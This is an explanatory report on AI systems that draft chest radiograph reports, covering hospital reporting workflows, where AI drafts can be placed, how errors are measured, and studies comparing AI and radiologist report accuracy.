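# AI-Drafted Radiology Reports: Assistant to the Physician or Independent Author

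## How does a scan become a signed report, and what does the AI write?

A radiology report describes what a medical image shows. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading such images, writes it for the doctor who ordered the examination, and that doctor usually acts on it. Over the past few years, engineers have built AI systems that produce this text directly from the image. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied one in routine use from November 2023 at Northwestern, a twelve-hospital academic system based in Chicago. They knew of no earlier test of this kind in a live radiology practice. Most of the evidence since then concerns chest radiographs (ordinary chest X-rays), and it may not carry over to other examinations. A chest radiograph is one or two pictures, while a CT or MRI examination can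 have hundreds, and an ultrasound report relies on measurements that the operator takes during the scan.

Hospitals want help with drafting because imaging is growing faster than the number of people who can read it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* reports that UK demand for CT and MRI grew by 8% in 2024, while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%. In the United States, outpatients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, waited 27% longer between scan and interpretation in 2024 than in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). The UK figures cover CT and MRI, but the drafting tools with the most evidence behind them read radiographs.

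### One chest radiograph, from order to signature

Suppose a doctor orders a chest radiograph for a patient with a fever and a cough. The order gives the reason for the examination, and the booking creates an identifying number that links the images and report to the patient. *Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging* describes an incident in which a missing booking left staff without a valid number, so identifiers were entered manually or incorrectly. As a result, examinations arrived late, became inaccessible or were filed in the wrong patient's record.

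A radiographer takes the image, and the machine sends it to the hospital's image store, called PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The study joins the worklist, the queue of unread studies, where software may move urgent cases up. When a radiologist opens the study, the screens show the new image, any earlier images of the patient's chest, and the doctor's reason for requesting it.

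Most radiologists then dictate the report, and speech-recognition software turns the dictation into text, often inside a template that already holds the headings and stock phrases for a normal chest. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* lists what the report should contain: the clinical information, the technique, a comparison with earlier examinations, the findings and, unless the report is brief, an impression. The findings describe what is visible, for instance a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and a heart of normal size. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, in this case probable pneumonia, and any recommendation, such as repeating the radiograph in six weeks.

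Referring doctors care most about the impression, or conclusion. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, a French national survey, they rated it about 4.5 out of 5 for importance. Some 17% read nothing else, so a mistake there affects everything they learn from the report.

The radiologist proofreads the text and signs it electronically. With this sign-off, a qualified physician approves the report and takes responsibility for it, with legal consequences that differ between countries. Signing also releases the report to the patient's record, where the ordering doctor and, in many hospitals, the patient can read it. A radiologist who later notices an error attaches a correction, called an addendum, to the original report.

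Addenda are rare. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues found them on 16 of 11,980 radiograph reports written before the AI was introduced (0.13%) and on 17 of 11,980 that radiologists wrote with its help (0.14%). They take the similar rates as a sign that quality did not change, but this is weak evidence because an addendum records only a mistake that someone noticed and corrected.

### Who drafts and who signs

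In that example, one radiologist did everything. Often two physicians share the work and pass a draft report between them, which is report text that no physician has signed off yet.

In Chinese hospitals, a junior physician routinely studies the images and writes the draft. A senior physician then checks it against the images, revises it and signs it electronically before the hospital system releases it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence at the hospitals, led by one in Wuhan, where the researchers tested their own report-writing model. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that both names stay on the report, the junior's as "initial interpreting physician" and the senior's as "reviewing physician".

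In most Chinese radiology departments, "junior physicians" include attending physicians as well as residents. Attendings generally need at least five more years to reach the next rank, associate chief physician. Of the fourteen juniors whom Wu and colleagues studied at a Shanghai hospital, ten were attendings, and three of those had more than ten years' experience. An American attending corresponds more closely to a Chinese associate chief or chief. So "junior physician" is best understood as the person who drafts the report and "senior physician" as the person who signs it, whatever their job titles.

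In the Shanghai study, senior radiologists corrected 1,953 of 8,338 emergency reports (23.4%), and the rate for radiographs alone was 20.7%. These figures exclude changes of wording and count only corrections that could affect a patient's care or cause a dispute. But the senior's version also served as the reference standard, so the rate mixes the juniors' errors with differences of opinion. The study's preferred term is "correction rate" rather than "error rate".

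American teaching hospitals have a similar pair, the resident, who is still in training, and the attending, who reviews the draft and signs. When a resident covers the night alone, emergency doctors treat patients on the resident's preliminary report because they cannot wait until morning. The American College of Radiology accepts this practice on two main conditions: the department must label and archive the text as preliminary, and someone must make sure the treating doctor learns of any significant difference in the final reading. Other countries do much the same. The *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* found that about half of the clinicians at this large Johannesburg teaching hospital read a report as soon as it appears. At night, that report is a trainee's text that no consultant will check until the next day.

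In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 overnight CT and MRI reports, and in 5.6% the discrepancy was serious enough to alter the patient's management. These rates aren't a sound basis for ranking the two systems, even though they look much better than the Shanghai ones, because the two studies counted different things on a different mix of scans.

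Many radiologists have no junior. They read scans, dictate reports and sign them alone, and the only check on their text is their own proofreading. With an AI draft, they no longer start from a blank page. In a Chinese department, the AI would be introduced where a person already drafts the reports.

### What an image-to-text model takes in and puts out

In the Northwestern system, for example, the model receives one square image with the current radiographs on the right half and a single earlier study on the left. It also receives a short text prompt that gives the name of the procedure, the reason for the examination, the type and age of the earlier study, and the name of the radiologist who will read the current radiographs, presumably because radiologists phrase things differently. An image encoder converts the image into numerical features. A text decoder, a small language model with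 125 million parameters, then generates the report piece by piece from those features and the prompt.

Half of the drafts were ready within three seconds. Each appeared as a template inside the radiologist's usual reporting software, and the radiologist could keep, change or delete any of it. Huang and colleagues compare this task to an attending's work on a trainee's report.

Other systems receive less information. The Wuhan model gets the chest image and a basic patient history, and the physician copies its text over from a separate computer. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, gave five models only a single frontal radiograph from an emergency department in Seoul, with no history or earlier images. Some of the models still produced sentences comparing the image with a previous one, and one draft mentioned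 a conversation with a physician that was not in the input. Lim and colleagues count any content that could not come from a single frontal image as hallucination. The models probably write such sentences because they learn from real reports, which are full of them.

The drafts also differ greatly in length. In the Seoul comparison, the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words. The models' medians ranged from 10 to 275 words, and a physician who takes responsibility for a draft has to read all of it.

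Most older radiology AI tools do detection or triage. They look for a particular abnormality, such as a lung nodule or a brain bleed, and mark the image or move the case up the worklist. They write none of the report, and they can add to the radiologist's work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. A drafted report also needs checking, but it at least saves some typing.

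Flagging and drafting overlap, because software can also search a draft for urgent findings. Northwestern did this for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung.

Some language models never receive the image. The physician reads the scan and dictates the findings, and the model turns them into an impression. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a similar use in ultrasound, where language models arrange findings into a structured draft. Such a tool cannot detect a shadow that the physician overlooked, but it can make errors when turning findings into a conclusion. *RadCoT*, a study of error detection in reports, gives a typical mismatch in which the findings describe a cyst in the liver and the impression omits it.

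Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) argue in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* that developers should validate transcription, impression drafting, finding suggestion and triage separately because the risks differ. The paper is a company's design document with no clinical results, but the argument doesn't depend on them, since a model that scores well at writing impressions may still be unable to read an X-ray.

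### How researchers count the mistakes

An omission leaves out a finding that is present, as when the radiograph shows a pneumothorax but the report describes clear lungs. A commission reports a finding that is not there. *RadCoT* includes an extreme example, an abdominal CT report that describes a male patient's uterus.

Neither word describes how harmful the error could be. An error is clinically significant if it is likely to change the patient's treatment, such as a commission that leads a surgeon to put a tube into a healthy chest.

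Radiologists grade one another's reports with RADPEER, a scale created by the American College of Radiology. A second radiologist looks at the same images and scores agreement with the original report, using a number for how forgivable any disagreement is and a letter for whether it is likely to matter clinically. The examples below come from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
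|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement | The second reader concurs |
| 2a | Understandable error, unlikely to matter | A 5 mm pneumothorax on a poorly exposed portable chest radiograph |
| 2b | Understandable error, likely to matter | An early lung cancer on CT, noticed only in retrospect |
| 3a | Error that a radiologist should usually avoid, unlikely to matter | A benign blood-vessel growth in a vertebra on MRI |
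| 3b | Error that a radiologist should usually avoid, likely to matter | A newborn's skin fold reported as a pneumothorax, after which the baby received a chest tube |

A lower RADPEER score is better, and studies of AI drafts often report the share of reports that received a 3b. Some papers, however, use the name RADPEER for a reversed scale. In *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation*, 5 means complete agreement and 1 means an important discrepancy, and Bai and colleagues also treat a higher score as better. Readers need to check which way each scale runs before comparing scores from two papers.

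Sensitivity and specificity are measured for one finding at a time. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the reader or tool detects, so omissions lower it. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the reader or tool correctly leaves unflagged, so commissions lower it. Northwestern tested its pneumothorax search in a silent trial, on live cases but with the output hidden from clinicians. Of 97,651 radiographs, 33 showed an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough for the radiologist to alert the clinical team. The system flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 72.7%.

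The system's specificity was 99.9%, but almost any tool that looks for something this rare will have a high specificity, because nearly every case is an easy negative. Of its 78 alarms, 22 were for radiographs where the radiologist's final report recorded no pneumothorax.

Both measures also depend on what the researchers treat as the truth. Huang and colleagues used the radiologist's final report, so a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed counts as a healthy chest. Lim and colleagues used a CT scan from the same day, which shows much that a radiograph does not. With CT as the reference, researchers can also measure the sensitivity of the radiologists' reports, and a model could score higher than the radiologists.

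## Where in the workflow can an AI-written report go?

A hospital can add AI-written text at several points in its workflow. The choice determines how many physicians look at a radiograph before the ordering doctor acts on the report, and whose work the AI takes over. The table lists six placements, from the most human involvement to the least. In those down to and including the direct-to-senior workflow, a physician signs every report, so the AI's use is auxiliary. In the rest, the AI issues some or all reports without a physician having read the examination, which is autonomous reporting. A physician's reading is independent if they form an opinion of the image before seeing anyone else's text, including the AI's.

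| Placement | Who reads the image first | Physicians who look at it | Who can catch an AI error | Whose labour the AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second reader:** the AI checks a report that a physician has written | The physician | One or more, independently of the AI | Whoever reviews the AI's alerts can dismiss false ones; an AI omission leaves the report unchanged | A human second reader's, where the hospital has one |
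| **Junior edits, senior signs:** the AI drafts | The AI | Two, neither independently if the draft is already on screen | The junior, then the senior | The junior's, in writing |
| **One radiologist edits and signs:** the AI drafts | The AI | One, not independently if the draft is already on screen | That radiologist | The radiologist's, in dictating or typing |
| **Direct-to-senior:** the AI draft replaces the junior's | The AI | One, not independently if the draft is already on screen | The senior | The junior's, in reading and writing |
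| **Normals only:** the AI issues reports on high-confidence normals | The AI | None for those normals; one or two for the rest | For those normals, the ordering doctor, if something seems wrong | Everyone who would have read the normals |
| **Every report:** the AI issues them all | The AI | None | The ordering doctor, or whoever reads a later scan | All the reporting physicians' |

### Checking a report that a physician has already written

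AI can act as a second reader after the physician signs a report, without changing the physician's routine. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested this on 25,104 chest radiographs that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported and signed. The software searched each image for findings that would matter if missed, such as nodules and pneumothoraces, extracted the findings from the signed text, and compared the two lists. It did not write reports, but a report-writing model could do the same job by producing its own text for comparison.

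The lists disagreed for 5,289 radiographs (21.1%). A radiologist on the software vendor's staff reviewed them all in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' radiologists then confirmed 35 as clinically relevant omissions: 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung). That is about 150 alerts for every confirmed omission. Some of the false alerts occurred because the software could not match vague phrases like "known extensive disease" to a particular finding.

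The 35 are a minimum because nobody rechecked the 5,242 alerts that the vendor's radiologist dismissed, and the method can't detect a finding that both the software and the original radiologist missed. The study was also retrospective, so it doesn't show whether patients would have benefited from the corrections.

### Editing a draft before sign-off

In the other auxiliary placements, the AI's text comes before the physician's. In the Wuhan-led trial by Bai and colleagues, junior physicians, residents with one to three years' experience, edited the AI's draft before a senior revised and signed the report. As a safeguard that routine use would lack, a second junior read every patient's radiograph without the AI, and both reports went to senior review. Bai and colleagues timed the juniors but only suggest that clearer drafts might speed up the seniors too.

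Huang and colleagues at Northwestern measured documentation time only on radiographs that radiologists interpreted without a trainee, so their results apply to a single radiologist editing and signing the report.

The direct-to-senior workflow also leaves one physician between the AI and the patient, but it does so by removing the junior. A radiologist who works alone gains a draft and keeps the same responsibility for the image. A senior physician who is used to a junior's drafts receives similar-looking text, but no person has studied the image. If the senior reviews at the old pace, the patient gets less human attention than before. If the senior slows down, the extra review time uses up some of the labour the hospital saved on juniors. Bai and colleagues list this workflow as future research and conclude that their system can't yet replace radiologists.

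### Issuing reports that no physician has read

Proposals for autonomous reporting mostly start with normal chest radiographs because they are so common. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence, reports that between 1% and 20% of preventive chest radiographs show disease, so most of the time radiologists spend on these examinations goes to confirming that nothing is wrong.

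*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* sets out a workflow for the United Kingdom, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The AI would classify some chest X-rays as normal and report them without human input, though the ordering clinician could still ask a radiologist to look. Whatever the AI's error rate, this check is limited because clinicians will ask only if something about the patient makes them doubt the report.

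Having the AI issue every report would also remove the physician from the difficult cases. In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, two prominent advocates of changing radiology's workflow, still judged complete automation less than optimal on the available evidence.

### A small pneumothorax that the AI misses

In the Dutch study, a radiologist reported a normal radiograph for a 20-year-old man with chest pain after a COVID-19 infection. The software found a small pneumothorax at the top of his left lung. Suppose the same radiograph arrives again, but this time the AI misses the pneumothorax and writes that there is none.

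An AI-written report can realistically miss a pneumothorax. Northwestern's search missed nine urgent pneumothoraces. Radiologists had described eight of them as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", while the AI's text reported no significant pneumothorax.

When the AI is a second reader, the physician first reads the image without help, and the software then looks for findings missing from the signed report. If the AI misses a pneumothorax, the omission does no harm as long as the physician reported it, but if the physician missed it too, no alert appears and the report stays wrong.

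**Junior edits, senior signs.** Two people can correct the draft, but they catch fewer errors than two independent readers would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the junior and the senior would each miss this pneumothorax one time in five. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. But the senior sees a draft that rules out a pneumothorax and that a colleague has apparently checked. If this makes the senior miss it whenever the junior did, both miss it one time in five. The true rate probably lies between these figures.

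**One radiologist edits and signs.** If the AI draft is wrong about the top of the lung, the error stays in the report unless the radiologist examines that area and corrects the sentence. Stock phrases in a dictation template can cause similar errors, but radiologists know that the template isn't based on the patient's image. An AI draft is, and it may be right about everything else on the radiograph, which makes the wrong sentence more believable.

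**Direct-to-senior.** The senior has the same single chance to see the air, but there is no longer a junior drafting the report who might have seen it first.

If AI-written reports go out without a physician's reading only when the AI is confident the radiograph is normal, a missed pneumothorax is riskier when it is the only abnormality. The AI may well classify that radiograph as a high-confidence normal, so no physician would read it. If the patient also had an obvious pneumonia, the AI would send the radiograph to a physician, who might then notice the pneumothorax too. Even after a normal report, an ordering doctor who can't explain the patient's chest pain may request a review.

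If the AI issues every report, each one goes out as normal even when the AI's confidence was low. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a large pneumothorax whom an emergency department discharged on a preliminary reading that had missed it. An attending radiologist later read the radiograph, and the hospital called the patient back after six hours. Under this arrangement, no attending would make that later reading.

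### What the physician sees, and when

Wherever in the workflow a physician edits the AI's text, the hospital still has to decide how much text the AI supplies and when it appears. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) lists the choice between full drafts and targeted findings among the decisions early users of these tools have to make.

Edits to a full draft can be extensive. At Northwestern, the word changes between draft and final report came to a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest radiographs and 63% for other radiographs.

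An AI can report selected findings by filling in a short list, and the physician confirms or corrects each item. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, a reader study at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. Eight residents and medical students read 35 bedside chest radiographs, first typing free text, then filling in an empty template, then correcting a template that the AI had filled in. Average time per radiograph fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then 25. Agreement with a panel of six radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the AI's suggestions. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers sometimes overruled it when it was right.

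However, the template covered only heart size, congestion, fluid around the lungs, opacities and collapsed lung tissue, with no field for pneumothorax. Readers looked at the regions the template covered and tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs. This happened whether the template was empty or filled in by AI, so the template itself directed their attention. A hospital that chooses short AI findings to save reading time also needs to decide who looks at everything else. The speed gains are less certain than they appear, because every reader used the three methods in the same order on the same radiographs.

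Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose another safeguard, linking the statements in a draft to evidence such as a measurement or a marked region of the image. A physician could then quickly check a nodule that the AI reports. The links would help much less with omissions such as the missed pneumothorax because, as the paper acknowledges, a statement that something is normal may have no particular object in the image to link to.

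The timing of the draft matters for both kinds of error. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, calls an AI a concurrent reader if its results are available while the radiologist interprets the images, and a second reader if they appear afterwards. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists describe choosing to work the second way. They study the radiograph, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then recheck the image where they disagree with it.

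*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's predictions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the predictions alongside the image, while the other eight had to record their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the predictions. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Seeing the predictions early made the radiologists more likely to agree with them, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The evidence on physicians' review of AI drafts covers this effect more fully.

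Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The radiologists who did so revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. Reading first therefore protects the physician's judgement when the AI misses a pneumothorax, but it also wastes much of the AI's help when the physician misses one. But the European guide cites studies of nodule detection on CT in which concurrent use was faster and only slightly less accurate. None of these studies tested drafted reports, which take longer than a list of flags to check against one's own reading.

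A third option is for the radiologist and the AI to write the report together. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first lists likely findings, which the radiologist can correct. As the radiologist types, the tool predicts the next stretch of text from the image, the findings and the words written so far, and shows it in pale grey. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it. A suggestion appears only when the model gives its next word a probability above 0.5.

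Three radiologists each reported 50 chest radiographs with the tool and without it. They accepted 59% of its suggestions. Average writing time was 105 seconds with the tool and 114 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. One radiologist was 27% faster with the tool, while another, who accepted the fewest suggestions, was 9% slower. These times run from the first keystroke to the last, so they exclude any time spent studying the image before typing.

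When the model suggests text as the radiologist types, the radiologist makes many small decisions instead of reviewing one long text. This could help or hurt when the model misses a pneumothorax on the image. If the radiologist has seen the air and types "small left apical", the model may suggest the right word, because its suggestions also depend on the text so far. But after "no pleural effusion or", the model will likely suggest "pneumothorax", and one keypress puts the false statement into the report.

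### Separate roles instead of a shared task

In all these designs, the physician and the AI examine the same image for the same findings. Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, and Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue against this arrangement in "Beyond Assistance", a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, quotes Rajpurkar describing radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

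Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that AI assistance often works less well than people expect because of two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, and automation neglect is giving good output too little weight. His strongest evidence is a study of 227 radiologists reading chest radiographs, which he described in a keynote covered by *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI alone separated diseased from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy, which he attributed to automation neglect.

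Rajpurkar and Topol propose giving the AI and the physician different jobs, in one of three ways:

- **AI first, then the physician.** The AI handles an early part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- **Physician first, then the AI.** The radiologist determines the findings, and the AI turns them into an impression or suggests follow-up.
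- **Case allocation.** The hospital sorts examinations by complexity and clarity. The AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get a combination of both.

Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that these leaders prefer case allocation, which has three forms: the AI rules out normal examinations (the normals-only placement), the patient's risk determines who reads the examination, or the examination's complexity does. They consider the AI-first model further off, because AI systems would have to become much better at handling clinical context before hospitals could use it widely.

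By this standard, most drafting workflows are poorly designed. A physician who edits an AI draft, whether junior or senior, still has to read the whole image to know whether the draft is right, so the AI and the physician both do the same task. The physician-first model avoids this duplication because the AI never examines the radiograph, but it saves only the work of writing the impression.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. In one of RSNA's examples, a trauma centre uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight, which is much closer to reading images than to preparing a patient's history. Case allocation still leaves some examinations for the AI and the radiologist to handle together, where bias and neglect can return. It also moves much of the risk to the sorting step. If the AI puts the young man's radiograph among the clear normals, a radiologist's undivided attention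 to the other cases won't help him.

Rajpurkar and Topol argue for the framework in their editorial but do not test it, and they ask hospitals to run pilots and publish the results. Evidence for choosing between the models is scarce because most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation instead of in use by radiologists, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out.

In the keynote, Rajpurkar described a more selective version in which the AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. This follows from his finding that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was uncertain, and that uncertain AI advice made performance worse. But a physician who overlooks a small pneumothorax usually doesn't feel unsure, so the AI's output would stay hidden in a case where it might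 have helped.

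## How accurate are AI reports that nobody has corrected?

At any stage of a hospital's workflow, the reviewer's workload and the patient's risk depend on how often AI reports are wrong before anyone edits them. The fair comparison is with radiologists' own reports, which also contain errors. On chest radiographs, the best specialised models now come close to radiologists on most measures and beat them on some. Weaker models make serious errors up to three times as often as radiologists.

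The studies behind these statements are weak. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, searched for peer-reviewed studies up to May 2026 and included 101. Of these, 36 concerned chest radiographs, and only five were prospective or took place in routine practice. They rated the risk of bias as moderate in 15 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none, which means that something in each study's design, such as the choice of cases or a lack of blinding, could have distorted the result.

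The reviewers could not combine the results into an overall error rate, because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. They graded the certainty of the evidence on safety, acceptance and workload as very low. All 68 technical tests in the review raised high or serious concern about how researchers handled failed outputs. This weakness probably makes the AI look better than it is, because blank or unusable reports may have been left out of the counts.

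### AI reports beside radiologists' reports

No pooled figure exists, so the best evidence comes from individual studies that graded AI and radiologist reports on the same images. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million pairs of chest radiographs and reports, then tested it on 2,145 radiographs. Four radiologists graded three reports for each radiograph, one written by the model, one by a radiologist and one by GPT-4Vision, an early general-purpose model. They accepted a report if they would have adopted it without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's.

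Huang, Zhu and Ni report that graders in the same study noted a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the rates were 11.3% and 9.7%, so the AI was slightly worse on both. (The review's text prints the wrong count beside the 11.3%, but the count in its table, 971 of 8,580, matches the percentage.) These rates do not separate harmless errors from clinically significant ones. The 8,580 ratings also include four for each radiograph, so they are weaker evidence than 8,580 separate cases would be.

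Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published a similar test in *Radiology* in September 2025. It included 1,539 people from intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and outpatient care, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). Seven chest radiologists graded the reports, and the comparison with radiologists' reports covered every setting except intensive care. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* reports that the graders found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable with minor revisions allowed. Without revisions, 66.8% of AI reports and 75.7% of radiologists' reports were acceptable.

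The AI also missed fewer abnormalities that needed follow-up but raised more false alarms. Its sensitivity for these abnormalities was 81.2% against the radiologists' 59.4%, and its specificity was 81.0% against 93.6%. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI would miss about 38 of them and raise about 152 false alarms, while the radiologists would miss about 81 and raise about 51. Whether the additional abnormalities the AI detects justify its additional false alarms depends on how serious those abnormalities are and who checks the false alarms.

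Lim and colleagues compared five models on 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded the reports without knowing who wrote them. Reports written by radiologists received 3b, the worst RADPEER score, in 13.9% of ratings, compared with 5.3% for the best model, Soombit.ai's AIRead. The other four models ranged from 16.8% for Google's MedGemma to 43.0% for Alibaba's Lingshu.

AIRead's lead over the radiologists calls for some caution, partly because one of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai. A national strike by junior doctors also left board-certified radiologists covering the emergency department for part of the study period, which may have worsened their reports. But the strike cannot explain the whole gap, because residents wrote the reports before it and their 3b rate was 13.3%.

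These three studies are also less independent than they look. Lim and colleagues state in their supplement that the model in Hong's paper was an early version of AIRead. Hwang's team tested KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model, whose training set matches that of Hong's model in size and number of hospitals. So the most favourable results seem to come from a single line of products.

Models from other developers have done less well against radiologists. *CXR-LLaVA* tested an openly described model on 150 radiographs. Graders found 72.7% of the AI reports acceptable with at most minor revision, compared with 84.0% of the radiologists' original reports. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of one of the company's earlier models. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and the American College of Radiology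 ran the evaluation in 2025 with 117 cases. Participants rated 65.4% of the model's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports.

| Study | Model | Usable unchanged: AI / radiologists | Usable with minor revision at most: AI / radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Early version of AIRead | 70.5% / 73.3% | Not reported |
| Hwang's study, from AuntMinnie | KARA-CXR | 66.8% / 75.7% | 88.4% / 89.2% |
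| Lim and colleagues | AIRead | 58.2% / 43.5% | 84.5% / 74.3% |
| Lim and colleagues | MedGemma | 42.9% / 43.5% | 71.4% / 74.3% |
| Lim and colleagues | Lingshu | 25.3% / 43.5% | 41.1% / 74.3% |
| *CXR-LLaVA* | CXR-LLaVA | 51.3% / 54.0% | 72.7% / 84.0% |

The share of radiologists' own reports rated usable without changes ranged from 43.5% to 75.7% across these studies. A model's acceptance rate therefore means little without the radiologists' rate from the same test.

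### General-purpose models

GPT-4Vision did poorly, and its successors have also lagged behind specialised systems in most published tests. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested diagnosis, not report writing, on 50 difficult cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 31% of the radiographs, 22% of the CT scans and 45% of the MRI scans. Board-certified radiologists scored 89%, 79% and 98%, and trainees scored between 53% and 58%.

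Mall and colleagues tested newer models on a simulation of the British fellowship examination for radiologists. Each of the 16 papers had 25 abnormal radiographs, mostly of the chest, and the model had to describe the findings. The average pass mark was 73 out of 125. GPT-5.4 had a median score of 44, Gemini 3 Flash 38 and Claude Opus 4.7 23, and none of them passed any of the papers. The strongest configuration of Harrison.ai's own model passed 10 of the 16.

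The comparison probably understates the general-purpose models' ability. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and cut Claude's answers off at 100 tokens, well under 100 words. They also estimated the pass mark with a formal method, which put it considerably higher than the company's radiologists would have. On four-option multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of image, GPT-5.4 picked the correct diagnosis 77.6% of the time, close to the 82.0% of Harrison.ai's model. However, a model writing a report has no list of answers to choose from.

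Later models also work differently. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 opening a chest CT scan with software tools, viewing it with display settings for lung and for soft tissue, and measuring the density of suspicious areas. In one case it labelled every abnormality correctly. These are classification tasks, so they do not show how well the model would write a complete report, but the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 should not be taken to represent the general-purpose models of late 2026.

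### Why a high score can hide a dangerous report

Most technical papers automatically compare the AI's text with a radiologist's report instead of having radiologists grade it, because automatic scoring is cheap and works on thousands of cases. The simplest scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. Others, such as BERTScore, use a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning.

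Mall and colleagues show how these scores fail. For one neck X-ray, the reference described worn discs and joints in detail, and the AI answered "Cervical spondylosis", the medical name for that wear. A radiologist would accept the answer, but its word-overlap scores were zero. For an X-ray of a shoulder with a fracture from a dislocation, another answer stated that the image did not allow a diagnosis. It also scored zero on word overlap, and both answers had a BERTScore of 0.819. For a chest X-ray showing fluid around the right lung, a report that denied any fluid scored 0.843, only slightly less than the 0.855 for an acceptable report. Mall and colleagues use these cases to promote their own score, which they admit can still credit a report that misses a subtle finding.

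The writing style of the reference reports can by itself change which model appears best. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reference reports in different styles, for instance by condensing the list of normal findings. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% of the rewrites would not change the patient's care. The researchers then scored nine models against both versions, using the same images and the same AI reports each time. On one widely used score, condensing the normal findings moved CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second.

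Human preference votes avoid the wording problem but can hide errors that both reports share. Flamingo-CXR, which Tanno and colleagues published in 2024, became an early landmark because radiologists often liked its reports as much as clinicians'. Huang, Zhu and Ni report that at least half the raters judged the AI report equivalent or better in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another. This measure treats a tie as a win for the AI, so a case can count as a success even if both reports miss the same tumour. Both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

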